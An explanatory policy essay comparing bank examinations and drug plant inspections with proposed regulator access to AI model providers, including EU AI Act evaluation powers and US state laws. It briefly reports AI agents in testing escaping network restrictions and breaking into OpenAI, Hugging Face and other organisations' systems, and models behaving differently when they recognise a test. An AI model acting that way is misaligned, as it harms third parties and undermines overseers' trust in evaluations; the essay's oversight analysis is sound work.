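# What regulator access to AI models can learn from bank examinations and drug plant inspections

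## Why supervisors need more than what firms tell them

Supervision means that a public authority continuously oversees a class of firms and can demand information from them and act on what it learns. Governments supervise banks, and drug regulators do much the same when they inspect drug plants. Researchers, and recently the head of a large artificial intelligence (AI) company, have looked to both as examples of how to oversee model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and make them available to others.

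In each of these industries, the supervisor has to act on facts that the firm holds. A bank knows which borrowers have stopped paying, and a model provider knows what its model did in tests that no outsider watched. A firm's report may be wrong because the firm is mistaken, too disorganised to know the facts, or lying, and a supervisor who only reads the report may not be able to tell which.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things the other cannot easily observe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, describes a chain of such relationships, in which the public relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. Appointing a supervisor adds another link, since the supervisor may depend on the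 firm for information, access and expertise.

### Bank examinations

A bank examination is a supervisor's review of a bank's books, controls and management. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks. Its examiners rate a bank's capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, according to the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025). Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank's assets are mostly loans, so their quality depends mainly on whether borrowers will repay. Liquidity is the ability to find cash when customers ask for it. An older edition of the guidelines gives public confidence, in the banking system and in individual banks, as the first reason for examinations.

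A bank's own figures can overstate its capital even when its managers sincerely believe them. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital, so it reports capital of 8 per cent of its assets. If $5 million of those loans will never be repaid but the bank still carries them at full value, its true capital is $3 million against $95 million of good loans, or a little over 3 per cent. The reported ratio is still 8 per cent. An examiner finds the loss by pulling loan files and asking where each borrower's repayments will come from.

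### Drug plant inspections

A drug inspector visits a plant or laboratory to check whether its processes and records meet the manufacturing rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example of why testing the pills is not enough. Testing destroys tablets, so a manufacturer may test 100 from a batch of 2 million and keep the rest for patients.

A sample of 100 tablets can miss a fault in a batch of two million. If one tablet in a thousand is bad, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but testing a random sample of 100 will find none of them about nine times in ten. Even if one in a hundred is bad, the test will find none more than a third of the time. Both figures assume that the test looks for the right fault and never misses it.

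The FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Regulations* therefore set minimum requirements for the methods, facilities and controls that a manufacturer uses to make a drug. Inspectors check whether staff calibrated the equipment, whether they were trained for the job, and whether a batch's record shows that they followed the process. In its guidance on the rules, the FDA tells manufacturers that inspectors can also review a plant's own investigations of failed batches. These checks depend heavily on the plant's records, which it can falsify.

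### What a supervisor of a model provider would want to know

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Those numbers are its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights. Most business customers don't handle the weights. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through a connection called an API (application programming interface). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps on its own, such as running code or browsing the web.

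A supervisor would ask what data and computing power went into training a model, what behaviour the training rewarded, and what changed between versions. It would also ask which evaluations the company ran, on which version, and what happened to any unfavourable results. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access limits meant to prevent people from misusing a capable model and to keep the model from reaching computers it should not. The useful questions about safeguards are how often they fail and who can switch them off. When there is an incident, the date staff first noticed something may matter as much as their later written account.

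A firm can give a supervisor an honest but wrong answer because it has not yet understood what happened on its own systems, as an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor who asked in June whether anything serious had happened might have received a sincere "no". A supervisor with the network logs would have had a chance to ask about the traffic, though it might not have understood it any sooner than OpenAI's engineers did.

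Long public reports do not solve this problem. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. That seems right, though there are legitimate reasons for some of the omissions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It responded by showing more to a few outsiders, to close the gap between their understanding and its own.

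METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of those outsiders. It read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such a difference can arise without anyone lying. Much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR's assessors found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers of the published version had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

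### Supervision, audit and evaluation

People often use "evaluator", "auditor" and "supervisor" interchangeably, but the three do different jobs. Suppose a provider states that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. An evaluator tests the model with such requests and reports how often it complied. An auditor checks the company against a claim or a standard, including whether it ran the promised tests on the right version and got the results it reported. A supervisor may draw on both, but it has continuing legal responsibility for watching the firm. It can ask for information beyond what the company's claim covers and act on the answer.

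In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at new products before they go on sale. They can start with informal advice and issue orders later if needed. Wills argues that this discretion also encourages firms to share information, because a forthcoming firm can hope for lighter treatment. Applied to AI, he says, these powers would let a government learn of advances that a developer has not made public and see how the developer uses its own models internally, whereas tests of a released product would come too late for either.

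The same discretion is also the main concern. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for firms and excessive deference to an industry that pays far better than the government does. He adds that a supervisor holding company secrets becomes a target for hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability. He thinks careful design can contain these problems, though the institutions he has in mind do not yet exist for AI.

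Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company by agreement rather than by law, fall somewhere between these roles. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that working on site and having the right to publish do not make someone a supervisor. A bank supervisor, they say, does not depend on the bank's willingness to pay, can escalate through known steps from a question to an order, and can ultimately block a dividend or freeze a product.

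Regulated firms often fund their regulators through levies, which is a problem only if a firm can use the payment as leverage. Even a public agency may be exposed to this pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) criticises an arrangement that requires the FDA to regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose fees support it.

### How the comparison arose

The drug regulator was the first model proposed for AI regulation. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", arguing that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that requiring approval before release would lead to technological stagnation.

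The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) developed the idea in more detail, using a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compared foundation models, which are AI models that can do a range of general tasks, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. The institute valued the FDA's wide access to information, including its power to inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems at will, and the rule that developers must prove their products safe and effective. It recommended requiring approval before a foundation model reaches the market. It also noted that medical devices have narrow uses, whereas a general model can fail in ways nobody thought to test.

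The AI Now Institute gave that limit more weight and called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. Its report found the FDA's methods easiest to apply to a finished application with a definite use. The institute suggested that financial regulation might be the better guide for the underlying model, because no one can list all of a model's possible harms in advance. It most admired the FDA's role in producing knowledge, since companies had to research how their drugs worked before they could sell them.

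Both institutes focused mainly on approval, the decision whether a product may go on sale. Plant inspection has a more modest aim, which is to check whether a firm does what it is supposed to do day to day. The objection that possible harms can't all be listed has less force against inspection, because an inspector can compare a company's conduct with its own procedures without such a list. However, this comparison can miss a poor procedure that the company follows perfectly.

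In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators the access of an employee, citing as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. By November Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law. Bank examination offers some precedent for starting with an agreement and moving to statute later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the Federal Reserve existed. When there were rumours about a member, the clearing house inspected that bank, and it suspended or expelled any that did not pass.

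### Where the comparison may break

AI has few agreed measures of risk. A bank examiner can start from a capital ratio and a drug inspector from a chemical test, but in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute described risk modelling for foundation models as poor or non-existent. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold suggest the measures were still unsettled in late 2026. Models also change quickly, so a finding may apply to a version that customers no longer use. And unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

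Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, take the point about change furthest, writing about banks that use AI. A traditional bank scorecard, the formula for deciding who gets a loan, was a short list of weighted factors. An examiner could read it, trace each factor to a document and ask why the bank had chosen it. The formula also stayed the same between visits. Now the bank rents a model that keeps changing and gives probabilistic answers. Not even the bank can fully inspect it, let alone the regulator. Juneja and Sane argue that demanding more documentation would push banks towards whichever models are easiest to document, or towards using none.

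They would have the supervisor examine the deployment instead, meaning the model as the bank uses it. Its outcomes should be observable, attributable to a cause and reversible by people. In their example, a bank's model decides which overdue borrowers get a phone call from an employee and which get an automated message. The overall repayment rate rises, but one group of customers receives fewer calls and does worse. The bank can detect this without anyone understanding the model's inner workings if it records the model version, action and outcome for every decision and keeps some accounts on the old method for comparison. It can then trace the gap to a version and switch back the same day.

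This argument is persuasive for a bank collecting debts, but it applies only partly to model providers. Unlike a bank that rents its model, a provider holds the weights, can keep a copy of every version, and ran the training itself. That gives supervisors more to inspect, even if the provider cannot fully explain what the weights do. Juneja and Sane prefer judging outcomes, but they accept that regulators should prescribe and check the process where harm would be catastrophic, irreversible or delayed. Switching back to last week's version helps a borrower who missed a phone call, but it does nothing about weights that a thief has already copied.

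## The right to enter and look in banks and drug plants

A bank examiner needs a legal right to see a bank's loan files. For US national banks, which have a federal charter, that right dates from the National Bank Act of 1864 and is now in section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), appoints the examiners and decides how often they visit. An examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and must send the Comptroller a full report on its condition.

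The section doesn't list the documents examiners may see, so a bank cannot object that a particular file isn't listed. Examiners may also question the bank's officers and agents under oath, and anyone who lies can be prosecuted for perjury. They may examine the bank's affiliates, roughly the companies under the same ownership or control, as far as needed to see how those companies deal with the bank. Otherwise, a bank could hide its worst loans by selling them to a sister company just before a visit and buying them back afterwards.

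Section 1820 of the U.S. Code's banking title requires the responsible agency to carry out a full-scope, on-site examination of every bank with federal deposit insurance at least once every 12 months. The OCC examines national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC divide the state-chartered banks between them. The interval can be 18 months for a smaller bank that has ample capital, did well at its last examination, faces no formal enforcement action and has not changed hands in the past year. If a bank fails any of these conditions, its last examination may not have been favorable, or the findings may be out of date.

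Congress recently raised the asset limit for the longer, 18-month exam cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion. Regulators put the change into effect in September 2026 and will keep monitoring qualifying banks' data between visits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). As many as 188 more banks may qualify, Sanneh reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026).

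### Examiners who stay

The OCC has kept teams of examiners permanently on site at the largest national banks, those with $100 billion or more in assets, according to the explanatory website PolicyRisk. These examiners can follow a problem from week to week instead of reconstructing a year's events from files, and they can learn which managers answer candidly.

Long postings also carry a risk of capture, in which examiners come to see the bank's problems as its managers do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this concern again in June 2026. It criticised the FDIC for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, as reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026). The drawback of rotation is that a new examiner may need a long time to learn how a complicated bank works.

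Even a permanent team can lack expertise. In June 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said all members of its large-bank teams would have to become commissioned examiners, a qualification that takes four years. Many members had never gone through the programme, according to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*.

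In September 2026 the OCC's Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, announced limits on the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Such a cap fits poorly with keeping a resident team at a bank.

### One examination, from request list to findings

The bank in the earlier example has $100 million of loans, $5 million of which borrowers will never repay. Before visiting, the examiners read the last report and the bank's regular filings and decide where to spend their time. This scoping alone can take a couple of months, according to *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), in which the consultancy PwC argues for a different system. The examiners then send a request list, which for a bank like this one would typically cover every loan's balance, payment history and internal grade, along with board minutes, lending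 policies and internal audit reports.

The loan list lets examiners choose which loans to check, which a chemist cannot do with tablets that all look alike. They would take the largest loans, overdue loans, loans to the bank's own directors and loans recently renewed on easier terms. They also need some loans the bank has graded as sound, because otherwise they would check only the problems it has already admitted. Suppose the bank has 400 loans and has graded 20 of them too generously. A random draw of 40 files will include at least one of the 20 about eight times in nine. One bad file won't reveal the whole $5 million, but it gives the examiners a reason to pull more files.

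That file might concern a hotel whose accounts show that it has not earned enough to pay its interest for two years. The bank has twice renewed the loan and added the unpaid interest to the balance, so nothing is overdue and the loan looks healthy on the list. This practice is called evergreening. An examiner would ask the loan officer where repayment will come from, and might separately ask the officer's manager the same question. If the officer mentions a valuation that is not in the file, the examiner can request it.

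The examiners discuss their conclusions with management and write a report, which regional and headquarters staff may review in draft. The report can include a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank must fix a problem. In this example, the examiners might tell the bank to recognise the loss on the hotel and to have someone other than the lending officer grade renewed loans. According to PwC, the process can take up to two years from planning to any enforcement action.

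### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The hotel finding concerns both a loss and a weak procedure. US regulators have been pushing examiners to concentrate on financial risk. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling its examiners to put material financial risks first, though a Federal Reserve (2026) speech said all its examination programmes would continue. Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that staff had reviewed every outstanding matter requiring attention, and that many concerned faults in procedure or documentation rather than threats to a bank's safety.

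The OCC and the FDIC then wrote this priority into a binding rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has caused material financial harm or is likely to if it continues. The rule also sets standards for matters requiring attention. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

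Regulators have also proposed changing the ratings that examiners give. Bowman said the revision would replace subjective assessments of management with measurable factors.

Supporters of these changes can point to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Federal Reserve staff had spent more than 20,000 hours supervising it in 2022. According to PwC, the Fed's own review found that they failed to escalate their response to growing liquidity and interest-rate risks. The case is good evidence that long hours of supervision do not guarantee results, but weaker evidence for making criticism harder to issue, because the supervisors pressed the bank too little. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks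 that AI makes worse.

A supervisor of model providers would have more trouble following the new approach. Because there are few agreed measures of risk, its best early evidence of a problem might be a missing test record or an unexplained change to a safeguard.

One reform makes physical access more important. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that the bank regulators said in July 2026 that they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on site, and would notify banks of data compromises within 72 hours. Reading a document at the bank avoids creating another copy that hackers could steal, which partly addresses Wills's worry about supervisors holding company secrets.

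### What a drug inspector may see

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374) allows drug inspectors to enter, at reasonable times, any establishment where a firm makes, processes, packs or holds drugs. They must first show credentials and give the person in charge a written notice. They may inspect records, files, papers, processes, controls and facilities that bear on whether the firm has broken the law.

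A drug inspector's power is narrower than a bank examiner's power over "all the affairs" of a bank. Section 704 excludes financial data, pricing data, sales data other than shipment data, and personnel data other than the qualifications of technical staff. Those two exceptions serve the purpose of the inspection, since shipment data help inspectors trace a bad batch and qualifications help them judge whether the person who tested it knew how. The section also excludes research data, except for certain data on drugs and other products that firms must already report or open to inspection.

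Copying these exclusions into a law on AI would be a mistake. Financial records include bills for computing power, and research records include training experiments, so both are obvious places to look for an undisclosed training run.

The FDA can also demand records before a visit or instead of one. It must describe the records it wants and explain why, and the firm must supply them within a reasonable time at its own expense. The agency may use them to meet some inspection requirements, but it can still visit. Requesting records costs less than a visit, but the inspector sees only what they knew to ask for and relies on the firm to find it.

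Another part of section 704 covers the studies behind an application to sell a drug. Inspectors may enter sites that the applicant or its contractors used, copy study records and access the electronic systems that hold them. They may also examine the equipment and procedures that produced the data. These powers are a closer precedent for checking AI evaluations than factory inspections are, because inspectors can see how a company arrived at a result.

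### One inspection, from notice to Form 483

The FDA's internal guidance divides a drug plant into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls. A full inspection must cover at least four of them and an abbreviated one at least two, according to *One Day at a Time*, an FDA Law Blog article (Richardson and Snow, 2026).

The inspector walks through the plant and chooses a few batches to trace through its records. For each batch, the inspector might check who weighed the ingredients, whether the tablet press stayed within its limits and what the laboratory measured. An operator's account of cleaning a machine may not match the written procedure. In the laboratory, the inspector can ask to see an instrument's original reading as well as the printed summary. An inspector who takes a sample must leave a receipt.

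Before leaving, the inspector must give the firm a written report of any conditions that suggest contamination or insanitary production. The FDA uses Form 483 for this and also lists other apparent departures from the rules on it, such as a laboratory repeating a failed test without recording a reason. The form contains the inspector's observations, not the agency's final decision. The firm can therefore start fixing a fault long before a bank might receive its examination report.

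### One-day inspections

In May 2026 the FDA announced a pilot of one-day inspections at sites that AI had helped identify as lower-risk. The criteria include the type of product, the results of earlier inspections and the way the site operates. The agency had completed about 46 by late April, Richardson and Snow report, and most ended with no action. Inspectors do not have to say on arrival that they plan to stay only a day, and they can extend the visit if they find something significant. They record their observations on Form 483.

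The results so far cannot show whether the method works. A clean result could mean that the AI chose safe sites or that one day was too short to find the faults. The FDA could tell these explanations apart by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites the AI marked as low-risk. It has not published which AI tools it uses to select sites, what data they rely on or where it sets the threshold. The pilot was due to run until the end of September 2026.

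The FDA also uses an internal AI system called Elsa to flag high-risk plants based on past inspections and reports of harm, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). The firm counts 694 more FDA inspections in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024. Short visits to safer plants could free inspectors for high-risk ones, if the FDA sorts the plants correctly.

### Does looking in person change what firms disclose?

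Comparing banks that examiners visited with banks they did not is usually misleading, because supervisors tend to visit the banks that worry them, and bad loans at those banks might have come to light anyway. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, avoided this problem by using data on unexpected inspections in Italy. The selection was quasi-random, meaning close enough to chance that the uninspected banks show roughly what would have happened at the inspected banks without a visit.

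After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning that borrowers were not repaying them as agreed, and lending fell for a time. Passalacqua and colleagues concluded that banks tend to under-report losses and keep renewing loans to weak firms unless someone checks. A later version of the study, published by the Bank of Italy, also reports changes in the banks' lending policies.

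This is the best evidence here that a visit changes what a firm reports, and it fits the hotel example closely. Some of the reclassified loans may have been reported honestly, since a bank can disagree with an inspector in good faith and still give way. The comparison also does not separate the effect of inspectors being in the building from the effect of closer scrutiny. The inspections were unexpected, and a visit that a bank has months to prepare for might reveal less.

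Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026) compared on-site inspections with desk-based reviews, using confidential data on large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. They measured how much money banks had set aside against losses on commercial property loans, relative to the loans, and compared changes in this ratio between banks that had undergone each kind of check and banks that had not. The ratio rose after on-site inspections and stayed higher. It rose immediately after desk reviews, but the effect was short-lived. Inspections are also more intrusive than desk reviews, so the study doesn't show that presence alone caused the difference. Desk reviews can cover many more banks.

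A large European Central Bank review of the quality of banks' assets led banks to reduce risk, but some of the reduction lasted only as long as the review. *Stressed Banks?* used records of individual securities and loans to follow banks before and after it. After the review was announced, the banks cut their riskier securities and their lending. When it ended, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier loans. A model provider could likewise tighten its safeguards for an announced review and relax them afterwards.

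Supervisors can also learn a good deal without visiting a bank. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines supervisors in Brazil who used software to analyse data remotely. When they acted on the results, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti) examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance. Banks under lighter surveillance did more to manage their reported earnings, and their market value fell by 7 per cent relative to their book value, which suggests that shareholders had also benefited from the supervision.

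### Access without permission

PwC's alternative would let banks in good condition replace traditional examinations with their own plans for finding and fixing problems. Supervisors would monitor progress and could still intervene. PwC expects internal governance and outside oversight to keep banks honest in their self-assessments. The Italian results give reason to doubt this, because those banks could already have classified their loans correctly, but many changed their classifications only after an inspection.

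Bank examiners and drug inspectors do not need a firm's agreement to begin. A bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or opt out, and the law penalises refusal. Examiners also do not need evidence of wrongdoing. They can arrive because 12 months have passed, so a visit is not an accusation, and a firm cannot avoid one by hiding its problems.

A broad right of access matters because the useful document is often one that nobody outside the firm knew about. The examiner in the hotel example learned of the valuation by asking the loan officer a question, then obtained it using the power to see all the bank's affairs. Bank examiners can also question staff under oath. Section 704 doesn't give drug inspectors that power, although they can talk to people as they inspect. The banking version is the better model for AI companies, where an engineer may remember a failed test that never made it into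 a report.

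## Access to AI models by law and by contract

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), has the closest equivalent in AI to a bank examiner's right of access. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's *Article 92*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the current text of the article on access to the models themselves.

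### When the AI Office may examine a model

The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the EU AI Act, but only if the documents and answers it has already requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

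An investigation of systemic risk would typically follow an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The AI Office can also start one without an alert, because Article 92 permits these investigations "in particular", rather than only, after an alert. In either case, the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

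Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional, but an outsider who does not know what systems a company has would struggle to specify which ones it needs access to. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing, which can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

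### What the access can include

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that each decision must specify the tools and components the Commission wants, the conditions and the time limit. A decision can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a provider could make access nearly useless by making it slow. A test with 100,000 prompts takes a little over a day at one prompt per second and more than two months at one per minute.

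The regulation's list of possible access begins with APIs, followed by "internal access". The regulation does not define internal access, but it presumably means access to the versions and systems that staff can use and customers cannot. Source code could show how the company trains the model, filters its answers and connects it to tools, but not how the model behaves, because that depends on the weights.

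An evaluator with a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters, or train it a little further to see how easily it stops refusing requests. An evaluator with access to the hosting infrastructure, the computers and software that run the model, could check which version customers are using and whether the safeguards are on.

The last item is access to inspect and modify the "system state" during a conversation with the model. The regulation does not define this term either, but it could naturally cover hidden instructions, stored memory and the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an answer. An evaluator might suspect that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. If researchers have found an internal pattern that tracks this recognition, the evaluator could suppress that pattern, which an ordinary API does not allow, and see whether the model behaves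 worse.

The Commission's access may include everything that the provider's own employees can access, and more. This makes it hard for a provider to argue that a kind of access is impossible or too dangerous if its engineers use it every day. The Commission must keep its request appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so it should not demand the model's weights to answer a question that a few prompts would answer. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A separate clause on logs of the Commission's activity is meant to protect the evaluation's integrity.

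This power gives deep access to the model, but not the access an engineer at the company also has to meetings, staff messages and colleagues. An implementing regulation cannot widen the law it implements, so a provider could reasonably contest a demand to sit in its offices and read its internal chat. The Commission can request documents under Article 91 of the Act, but it has to know roughly what to ask for.

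The EU has written broader powers into other laws. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, Commission officials can enter the premises of the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Act's section on supervising general-purpose models has no article granting this power.

Other parts of the 2026 regulation make refusal riskier for a provider. In urgent cases, if initial evidence points to an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can also define how, and for how long, a provider shares information in real or near-real time. This could support something closer to continuous monitoring than to a single test.

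Providers have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission must generally protect their business secrets. If a provider does not justify a claim of secrecy when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### Who does the examining

The Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct an evaluation. It may invite applications, pick from a standing list it keeps, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security.

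To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It also considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward for an expert such as METR, which knows more about Anthropic's internal work than almost any other outsider, largely because it has an agreement with Anthropic. The regulation does not ban experts with such agreements, but the Commission must take the agreements into account.

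A provider can object to an expert and give its reasons, but this ends the appointment only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt or who fails to protect secrets.

### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development activity before release. On a narrow reading, the AI Office therefore cannot evaluate an unreleased model under Article 92.

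The duties to test a model, document it and report serious incidents apply only when someone places it on the market. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view", 2026) calls this a structural gap in the law. It notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were for internal research and that OpenAI never planned to release them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of reach.

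There are several arguments for the other side:

- Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would do little if the Act ignored everything before release.
- The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. They count later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life.
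- A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, says the duties should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that some internal uses do count, such as a model that does essential work on a product. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.
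- Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers is certainly acting in the real world. This seems the weakest argument, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The strength of these arguments may depend on how a model was trained. Suppose a company sells one model and is testing its successor. If the company made the successor by further training the same base model, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and that the new training is part of its lifecycle. This argument fails if the successor comes from a fresh pre-training run. The Commission would then have to rely on the word "development" in an article that applies only to models the Act already covers. The narrow reading looks strongest for a new research model that the company never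 intends to sell.

The AI Office has not accepted that testing is off limits. It has sent information requests about the Hugging Face incident and about a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin reports that Euronews journalist Luca Bertuzzi called the two cases the first test of the AI Act's limits.

The dispute matters because some of the most serious incidents have happened during internal testing. Section 704 similarly bars US drug inspectors from seeing most research data. But a drug in early research usually stays in the laboratory, while an AI agent in testing may have a network connection.

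### State laws in the United States

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

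None of these duties gives state officials the right to enter a model provider's offices or inspect its systems, as bank examiners can at a bank. A state attorney general who suspects a violation can usually demand documents under general investigative powers, but this is different from visiting every developer each year regardless of suspicion.

RAISE places its new oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so already employs people who know how to examine a company. But the department's power to examine banks does not automatically extend to model providers, and the office would need its own legal authority to send examiners into those companies.

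The state laws are in one respect clearer than the EU's about unreleased models. Huxiu notes that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model towards the law's threshold, and that Illinois lists development itself as a trigger. The main disclosures are due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model. But California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California officials are therefore entitled to a developer's own summary of the risks from a model that the AI Office may have no right to examine.

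The Illinois audits could go further, because an auditor needs to see evidence inside the company to do the job. How much this adds will depend on whether the auditor has to check anything beyond the company's own framework.

### Access through the banks' suppliers

US bank regulators have an older power that could cover some AI companies. Banks have long hired other firms to process payments and keep accounts. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 stops banks from avoiding examination of that work by contracting it out. Under section 1867 of the U.S. Code's banking title, a regulator may examine a supplier's work for a bank "as if such services were being performed by the depository institution itself". The bank must also tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

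Suppose a bank uses an outside company's AI model to read loan applications and extract applicants' income and debts. The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work, so there is a good case that it covers this service. An examiner could then ask the model provider how it tests a new version before using it for the bank's requests, who can change the bank's settings, and what happens if the service fails. It is less clear that the Act would cover a model that advises the bank's managers on strategy.

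The power covers only the services a supplier provides to banks. It would not naturally extend to a research model that no bank uses, or to tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. Many banks also reach models through a cloud company, which puts another contract between the examiner and the model provider. US examiners have been told to concentrate on material financial risks, so they may not spend much time on an AI supplier unless its failure could seriously hurt a bank.

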